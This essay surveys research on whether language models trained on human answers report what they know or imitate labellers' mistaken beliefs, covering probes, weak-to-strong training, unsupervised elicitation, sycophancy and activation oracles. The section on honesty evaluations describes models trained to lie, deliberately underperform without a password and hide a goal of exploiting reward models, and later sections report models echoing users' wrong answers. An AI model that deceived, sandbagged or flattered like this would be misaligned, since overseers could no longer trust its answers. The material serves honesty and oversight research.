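Suppose a French business letter ends by assuring the reader of the writer's "distinguished sentiments". This is a routine formula, but someone with only a dictionary might take it for warmth. A model is then asked whether the writer is fond of the reader. A question-answerer says the phrase is a formality. A human imitator says yes, because a person with a dictionary would think so. A model that has failed to generalise may instead explain what "sentiments" means.

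Training for plausibility removes the irrelevant definition but not the imitator's answer, which judges who don't know French may find more convincing than the true one.

That answer alone doesn't prove that the model is imitating the labellers, because a model that never learned what the phrase means could make the same mistake. Experimenters would also need evidence that the model knows the meaning, and that its answer about the same letter changes when the labellers' beliefs change.

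If existing models generalised well, Christiano would see loss-gaming policies as the main reason for pessimism about generalisation. If they generalised badly, he thought researchers would have more ordinary problems to work on first.

### Misconceptions in human text

TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, uses common misconceptions to measure how often models repeat human falsehoods. A model that has only learned to predict text will probably repeat them, since people write them down. Such repetition is little evidence of what the model would do after developers trained it on correct answers.

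More recent models do well on the test after such training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to classify TruthfulQA answers as right or wrong. Trained on correct labels, it reached 92% accuracy. Without fine-tuning or examples, pretrained models often did no better than chance.

The result doesn't show whether the model had learned to answer questions or to imitate people. People call a belief a misconception only when they know it is false, and many of them write about it. A model that imitated a well-informed writer would therefore also score highly. A test can distinguish the two only if it uses facts that the model has learned but its labellers don't know.

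### Small models as labellers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created this situation by using a small model in place of the human labellers. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and used its predictions, including its mistakes, to fine-tune a much larger model. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure was

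gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as if all its labels had been correct scores 1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and varied in pretraining computation by a factor of about ten million.

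| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

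Students did better than their supervisors in almost every case, so they weren't pure imitators. But Burns and colleagues also found signs of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would need the correct labels to find that moment.

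Students also agreed with their supervisors too often. Suppose a supervisor labels 70 of 100 examples correctly, and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student must share at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. On all three kinds of task, Burns and colleagues found students agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

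A student may make the same mistake as its supervisor because it learned the mistake from the supervisor's labels, or because the question is hard for both. The copy of the student trained on correct labels helps to separate these cases. If that copy gets a question right and the student gets it wrong, the supervisor's labels probably caused the mistake.

Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but the trend may be weak. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), students given ordinary fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors 87% to 90% of the time across model sizes.

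*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers another explanation for students that do better than their supervisors. A student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75% if the two know different things, because the student can combine what it knows with what the supervisor knows. The improvement is then partly ordinary learning from the supervisor, so it doesn't measure only how well training brought out what the student already knew.

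Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions. Let f be the student's prediction, w the supervisor's label, and f̂ the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The loss becomes

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE (cross-entropy) measures how far f is from the given target, and α sets how much weight the student's own opinion receives. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the fall in agreement came from examples that the supervisor had got wrong.

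Burns and colleagues say that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiment than with human supervisors. The large models had learned to predict text written by people, so they had not already learned to predict the mistakes of the small language models that supervised them. The confidence term might also behave differently with human supervisors, because it strengthens whatever the large model already predicts, which could be what a person would say.

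The researchers' second concern was that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests, so they also ran an experiment on images. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled pictures for a network pretrained on unlabelled images. The network reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the best network of that kind trained on correct labels. This makes it less likely that the main result depended on having seen the answers in text, but the image network also had no model of human labellers.

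### Training on easy questions

Developers can avoid wrong labels by training only on easy questions. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a model on easy data is surprisingly effective at teaching it hard tasks.

Burns and colleagues got mixed results with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. They fine-tuned models on easy puzzles, with maximum ratings between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

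On the language tasks, large models often did well after training on easy examples, but adding harder examples generally raised accuracy further. Every label in this comparison was correct, so mistakes by labellers can't explain the difference.

A model could fail on hard chess puzzles because it had learned simple tactics that don't work on them, or because it had learned to play like someone who can solve only easy puzzles. Its accuracy would be the same either way, so experimenters could look at which wrong moves it makes. A model that imitates weaker players should make the mistakes they tend to make, even in positions where the same model finds the best move after training on hard puzzles.

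### Labels without labellers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues removed human answers from training altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of examples and looks for the labels that best fit together. The score of a set is

score = α · Σ log P(label of example i | example i and all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The last term prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling every answer true. It uses simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

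The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid settling on a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
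|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of these results at first because they looked too good. They repeated the experiment after removing the correct labels from the data file, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

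The blog-post task is the most useful one here because people are bad at it. Five annotators got about 60% right, so a model that predicted their guesses would also be right about 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time. The method got the model to use knowledge that the annotators lacked.

The comparison with training on human answers is less informative. Models given the annotators' answers did worse, but there were only 48 such answers, and only 53.8% of them were correct. Labels this close to chance would give poor results whether or not the model was imitating the people who wrote them.

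*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects such methods to the simplicity prior. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a set of behaviours. A more probable set has a shorter description when the model is used to encode it, so looking for the most coherent labels means looking for those with the shortest description. The method will therefore find whichever concept that fits the examples is simplest for that model, whether that is truth or "what people believe".

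Wen and colleagues showed that the method can miss a concept completely. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but the prompt asked only which of two poems was better. Mentioning the sun is not part of what a model has learned about good poetry, and the method did no better than random guessing.

### When a person's opinion is easier to find than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the examples contain a competing concept. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and compared methods that need no labels with methods that train on an easier task. Some methods prompt the model, and others train probes on its internal activity.

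In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a statement to each prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, so the character's opinion gave no information about which was right. The accuracy of most methods still fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and within two points when they changed the tense.

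This experiment comes close to separating imitation from confusion, because it changes what somebody believes without changing the facts. The other changes did much less harm, so general sensitivity to irrelevant details doesn't explain the result well. But none of the methods was trained on the character's answers, or on human answers to the maths problems. The result therefore shows that these methods can mistake a person's opinion for the truth, but it doesn't show that training on human answers makes a model repeat that opinion.

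Another test used statements by politicians and other public figures, each with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers suspect that political leaning is the more prominent feature for the model.

Unlabelled data also caused problems unrelated to imitation. For example, a set of computer commands collected to find malicious ones may contain almost none. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them achieved an AUROC above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained only to compare the sizes of numbers reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

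The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, every method without correct labels for the task was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

These results don't overturn those of Wen and colleagues. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work, not internal coherence maximization itself, and they left out methods that fine-tune the whole model. But their results do make the earlier benchmarks less reassuring, because a developer without correct answers to compare against wouldn't notice that the method had found the wrong concept.

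### Models that say what they believe is false

The experiments so far look at whether a model's answers reflect what it knows at all. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic took models that already gave false answers and tried to make them honest. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

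The experiments used five situations. In two, an ordinary version of Claude was under pressure from its prompt. In the other three, researchers had fine-tuned a model to hide or misreport something.

| Situation | False or missing information | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Picks the wrong option when the user plans to do harm | Picks the right one when the question is neutral |
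| Assigned role | Says something false that suits its role | Gives the true answer without the role |
| Missing password | Gives wrong answers to maths problems | Solves them when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | Denies knowing of an encrypted instruction | Follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Denies that it tries to exploit flaws in reward models | Other kinds of prompt make it reveal signs of the goal |

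Wang and colleagues used no labelled examples from these situations, since developers wouldn't have any when it mattered. Their best method was to fine-tune the model on unrelated conversations in which it was instructed to deceive but answered honestly. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code or web text had much less effect, so the gain didn't come merely from disrupting the earlier training.

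The improvement was uneven. The best combination reached about 80% or more with harmful requests, assigned roles and secret instructions, but it recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocked. The hidden goal was the hardest case. Honesty training reached 36% there, and prompting alone reached 10%.

Models could also identify their own false statements fairly well when asked, even when researchers had trained them to make those statements. The average AUROC was 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. More complicated methods, such as adding noise to the network's activity or training a separate honest persona, did worse overall than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

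The researchers trained the missing-password model to imitate a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when there was no password, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4, when there was. General honesty training made it less likely to answer like the weaker model, although none of the training examples concerned maths. This is some evidence that developers can make a model imitate less without knowing the right answers. Wang and colleagues are cautious about this case, however, because the model may not have recognised its wrong answers as wrong when it gave them.

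The secret instructions are a better test of whether a model trained to be honest is also honest about things people can't see. In the honesty training, anyone who read the model's instructions could tell that they were deceptive, so the model could have learned to say whatever such a reader would consider honest. The model often revealed the encrypted instruction too, even though a reader who doesn't know the code can't tell what it says. But the code only shifted each letter by 19 places in the alphabet, so a person could break it with a little effort. It may be harder to get a model to reveal knowledge that people can't obtain.

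For three of the five situations, the researchers established what the model knew by removing the pressure or supplying the password. That wouldn't work on a model that imitates people, which would deny the threat to Alice in a neutral conversation too. The evidence from the secret instructions would apply better to such a model, since it comes from what the model does.

### Changing the labellers

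Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results with human supervisors who know much less than the model, such as eight-year-olds. Language models' training data includes a great deal about how children think, whereas the experiments with small networks lacked this kind of prior exposure to the supervisor's thinking. If a model trained on the children's answers repeated childish mistakes that it could avoid after training on correct answers, that would be much better evidence of imitation than copying the errors of a small network.

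If the model repeated mistakes from the children's answers, there would still be two possible explanations. It might be predicting what a child would say, or it might have learned directly which patterns in the questions go with which mistakes, as the image classifiers did with wrong labels.

Christiano's French experiment suggests a way to separate these explanations. Developers could train a model only on correct answers about grammar and definitions, and include with each question a short description of the person who answered it. They would then ask about the tone of the business letter twice, describing the person first as an English speaker with a dictionary and then as someone who grew up in Paris. A model that answers questions would call the closing phrase a formality both times. A model that can't interpret the phrase might be wrong both times. A model that imitates people would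 call the phrase warm when given the first description and a formality when given the second.

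## Whether networks keep the truth and human belief apart

A model's answers can suggest that it imitates people, but they don't show which parts of the network produced those answers. According to the reuse argument, a model that imitates people will answer with parameters it learned for predicting them.

In Alice's case, the network should then represent both the blackmail and what a viewer would conclude from the footage. Only one of these should determine the answer. Researchers could find out which by changing one representation at a time.

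| Change inside the network | Question-answerer: "Will anyone threaten Alice?" | Human imitator: "Will anyone threaten Alice?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Remove the blackmail but keep the viewer's belief | No | No |
| Make the viewer believe in a threat but keep the blackmail | Yes | Yes |
| Do both | No | Yes |

Researchers could also disable the parts of a network that predict people. An imitator would then fail even on easy questions, such as whether Alice took the train. A question-answerer could still answer them, unless it uses its model of people to interpret questions or choose its words.

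### Reading and changing activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. They change with the input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Most layers in current language models contain attention heads, small components that move information from one token to another.

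A linear probe reads activations by adding them up with different weights. For a list of activations x, it computes

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

where w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the network on statements they have labelled true or false. They then adjust w and b until p(x) is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

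If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and watching the output. They can push the activations in the direction given by w, switch off an attention head, or copy activations from one prompt into another.

Both methods work on activations, but the reuse argument is about parameters. Even if a network represents what is true separately from what a person believes, it could use the same parameters to work out both.

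### Beliefs about characters in stories

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked at whether small language models represent both what is true and what a person believes. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

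In Mistral-7B, many attention heads carried information about what was true. Probes could not detect what the character believed from most heads, but they did so with more than 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so a single probe could detect whether the character was mistaken.

The researchers then pushed the activations in various directions and asked the model what the characters believed.

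| Direction of the push | Accuracy when the character knows the truth | Accuracy when the character is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

Without a push, Mistral usually answered with the truth when asked what a mistaken character believed, which is the opposite of the mistake a human imitator would make. Pushing the model towards the difference between truth and belief doubled its accuracy on mistaken characters (last row), so that difference affected its answers.

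The same direction also raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character would do next, so predictions about beliefs and actions seem to draw on some of the same representations. A model that imitates people could reuse such representations to answer factual questions, but this experiment can't show whether a model does so, because all the questions were about the characters.

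The task in the stories was also easier than predicting a labeller, because the stories stated who had seen what. Nothing in the footage of Alice describes the person who will write the training answers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) is a little closer to the Alice case because it examines a model that takes video as input. Probes on many of the model's attention heads could decode what the main character believed.

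Models' representations of other people's beliefs may be fragile, however. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports later work finding that models' representations of what is true in a story are fairly stable, while their representations of what characters believe shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. A model that relied on such representations to imitate people would do so erratically. This may be less of an obstacle for larger models, since GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the questions about what mistaken characters believe in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

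### Searching for truth without labels

The probes for Noor's story needed labels, which the researchers could supply because they knew the whole story. People can't label the questions that matter most, so Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a representation of truth without labels (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022).

Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a yes–no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe reads the model's activations for both versions and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

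L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The other term penalises a probe for giving both versions 50%. The method also subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Beginning prompts with a series of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

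That probe read the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When the researchers probed the part that writes the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The model therefore seemed to hold information that it did not fully use in its answers. But it may not have been imitating the wrong answers in the prompt. Burns and colleagues found that models behaved much the same when those answers were right, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They also didn't test the method on models that actively lie.

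A person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. Someone who is sure that Alice is paying rent will also reject the statement that she isn't. This weakens researchers' earlier hope that few features other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the problem is much more general. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero. The loss is therefore the same whether the probe tracks the truth, what a labeller believes, or the presence of the letter k. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that one can always be linear.

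The researchers then showed that the problem arises in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each with a supposed expert's randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels predicted the expert's opinion accurately, but not whether the review was positive. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt could similarly lead the methods to predict the added word rather than whether the review was positive, so the problem isn't specific to people's beliefs.

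A subtler test used a character who sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt included some of her earlier answers but not her answer to the final text. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search matched the answer she would have given about companies. These probes were accurate on other topics and differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values.

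Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the network had kept the information about the truth, and the methods that used no labels had picked out something else. This supports the idea that a network can represent the truth alongside a conflicting opinion, but gives little evidence of which one its answers would reflect.

The probes may not have found anyone's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film test, a probe could be detecting only whether the expert's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt. Matching words can't explain the test with companies, where the character hadn't yet given an answer. But the network could have represented a rule such as "reverse the answer for companies" without representing what she believed.

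*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to how the method prepares its data. The most prominent difference between the two versions of a question is the word at the end, and subtracting the averages removes it. The search then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge. The 2026 experiments with maths solutions showed that a character's opinion could still mislead methods that use no labels.

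One proposed solution was to list all the features that behave like truth and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs could add another feature that behaves like truth.

### Models trained to make one person's mistakes

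In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes on models they had trained to make systematic errors. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

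They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The model answers correctly when the prompt has Alice's name, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Both kinds of probe would fit the training examples and give different results only on Bob's prompts. In the same way, answering questions and imitating people both fit human answers that are correct.

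In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful cases, and 75% when its probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In later layers, some probes followed the model's false output instead.

Information about the truth remained even in the last layer. A probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's. The probe could therefore detect the truth almost as well when the model was about to give a wrong answer as when it was about to give a right one.

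The experiment also shows that training a model to give false answers doesn't necessarily remove its knowledge. But it isn't a close test of reuse, because Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. In one dataset, he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". A network can learn this rule from the text without working out what anyone believes.

Training also encouraged the models to keep the truth accessible, because they had to answer Alice correctly. But a model that imitates people may never answer directly from its world model.

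Mallen and colleagues used Alice's easy questions to build a detector that flags unusual activations. Without seeing any false answers, the best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Bob's name made these models switch to a different method of answering, which the detector could pick up. It might find nothing unusual in a model that imitates people, because such a model uses the same method for every question.

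### How a probe can learn to imitate

Training a probe on human answers is ambiguous in the same way as training the network on them. If the network represents both the blackmail and the viewer's beliefs, the probe could learn to read either.

A linear probe's small size doesn't solve this problem. The probe has one weight for each activation and one constant, whether it learns to detect the truth or the viewer's beliefs. If the network already represents both in a form that a linear probe can use, the number of parameters gives no reason to expect the probe to learn the truth. Training may favour whichever representation separates the labelled examples more cleanly. Predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the viewer's beliefs, as they do when developers train a whole network.

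The quirky models let researchers test for this on questions where they know the truth and the labellers were wrong. Mallen and colleagues found that their methods without labels rarely followed the model's false output, but these methods were less accurate even on the kind of question they had been trained on. Training them on all the questions, instead of only Alice's easy ones, made them worse at finding the truth on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap recovered by contrast-consistent search fell from 54% to 15%.

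### How a user's mistake reaches the answer

When a model repeats a user's mistake, researchers can trace how the user's stated belief affects the answer to a factual question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and told each that the user believed a particular wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions that the models couldn't have answered correctly anyway, so it doesn't measure how often they went against what they knew.

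The researchers converted the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. When the prompt included the user's opinion, a preference for the user's answer emerged around layers 16 to 19 of 32, and the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion therefore seems to have prevented that preference from forming, although the researchers describe it as overriding the model's knowledge.

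Copying last-layer activations from a prompt without the user's opinion into one with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction increased it. The answer is almost finished by the last layer, so the test provides little evidence about where the user's influence came from.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used only questions that a model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after the user stated a wrong answer. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, which might move the correct answer from D to B. The model's output changes from D to B in both cases, but the user's opinion causes only the first change.

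Copying activations between prompts one layer at a time showed that the swapped letters affected the answer from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, while the user's opinion began to affect it around layer 12. The opinion entered through a small group of early attention heads, and later heads retrieved the user's answer instead of the correct one.

Probes could recover the user's answer from the early attention heads, but little about the correct answer. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the agreement with the user but barely lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the user's opinion was spread across more heads.

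The early heads did more than copy words. When the user described the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming hydrogen, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. When the user didn't give an answer and only asked "Are you sure?", just four were the same. Some of the other heads seemed to work by suppressing the model's original answer.

In these models, separate components carry the user's opinion, but the same later heads retrieve the answer whether it is the user's or the correct one. Because attention heads consist of parameters, this comes closer to showing that the two kinds of answer share parameters than a probe alone could. It suggests that the last steps of answering are shared and that developers can partly remove the user's influence before those steps.

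The models may still imitate people when no user states an opinion, since predicting a well-informed person's answers would also give high accuracy on exam questions. The user also states the mistaken belief outright, whereas a model imitating people would have to infer what a labeller believes. To connect the early heads with the human model, researchers could check whether those heads also help predict what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. Chen and colleagues studied only models with seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

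*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that sycophancy comes from how models update on a prompt, rather than from imitation. Models revise their answers when a prompt contains new information, which is usually desirable, but on this account they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models sided with the source more often. A model that only repeated the user's belief would not have done so.

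The paper also identifies a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open-source models. It warns that reducing sycophancy may make a model generally less responsive to its context. If so, agreeing with a user relies on some of the same mechanisms as learning from a prompt, but this would not show that it shares mechanisms with predictions about people.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. A user's claimed expertise changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, although a professor's opinion should be better evidence than a beginner's. "I believe" also produced more agreement than "they believe" at the same level of claimed expertise. But a model could give little weight to credentials and still give more weight to an outside source than to a user, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

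### Models that describe activations

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one example, the other model was playing Taboo and had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word.

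An activation oracle is a kind of reporter. Developers could give one the activations of the network that predicts Alice's day and ask it whether anyone will threaten her. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on more varied tasks improved their oracles, including on questions unlike those in training. An oracle could still give a good answer without drawing on the other network's knowledge.

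*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a model that describes another model's activations needs them, by giving it only the text that the other model received. If it does just as well, a correct description doesn't show that it learned anything from the activations. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing. In some experiments, the two models were also of the same type, so they had learned many of the same facts in training. A correct answer about geography, for instance, might come from the describing model's own training.

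Removing the activations doesn't show what an oracle does when it has them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers from that text. This closely resembles imitation through predicted observations. In Alice's case, an oracle might reconstruct the footage, find a payment labeled "rent" and answer that nobody will threaten her, even though the activations also contain information about the blackmail.

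The Taboo example doesn't fully rule this out. The model never says the secret word, but if the activations come from partway through a game, it has already given hints. An oracle that reconstructed those hints could guess "tree" as any player would. A stronger test would use a fact that the model has worked out but that neither a person nor another model could infer from the text.

One of the standard training tasks may even encourage text inversion, because it rewards an oracle for predicting the tokens before or after a set of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies problems with this task and with the standard set of training conversations. It proposes using better conversations and taking activations from several layers and token positions, but says the largest gains will probably come from improving the prediction task.

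Better training tasks would not solve the problem of grading, because developers can mark an oracle's answer about the blackmail as correct only if they already know about the message on Alice's phone.
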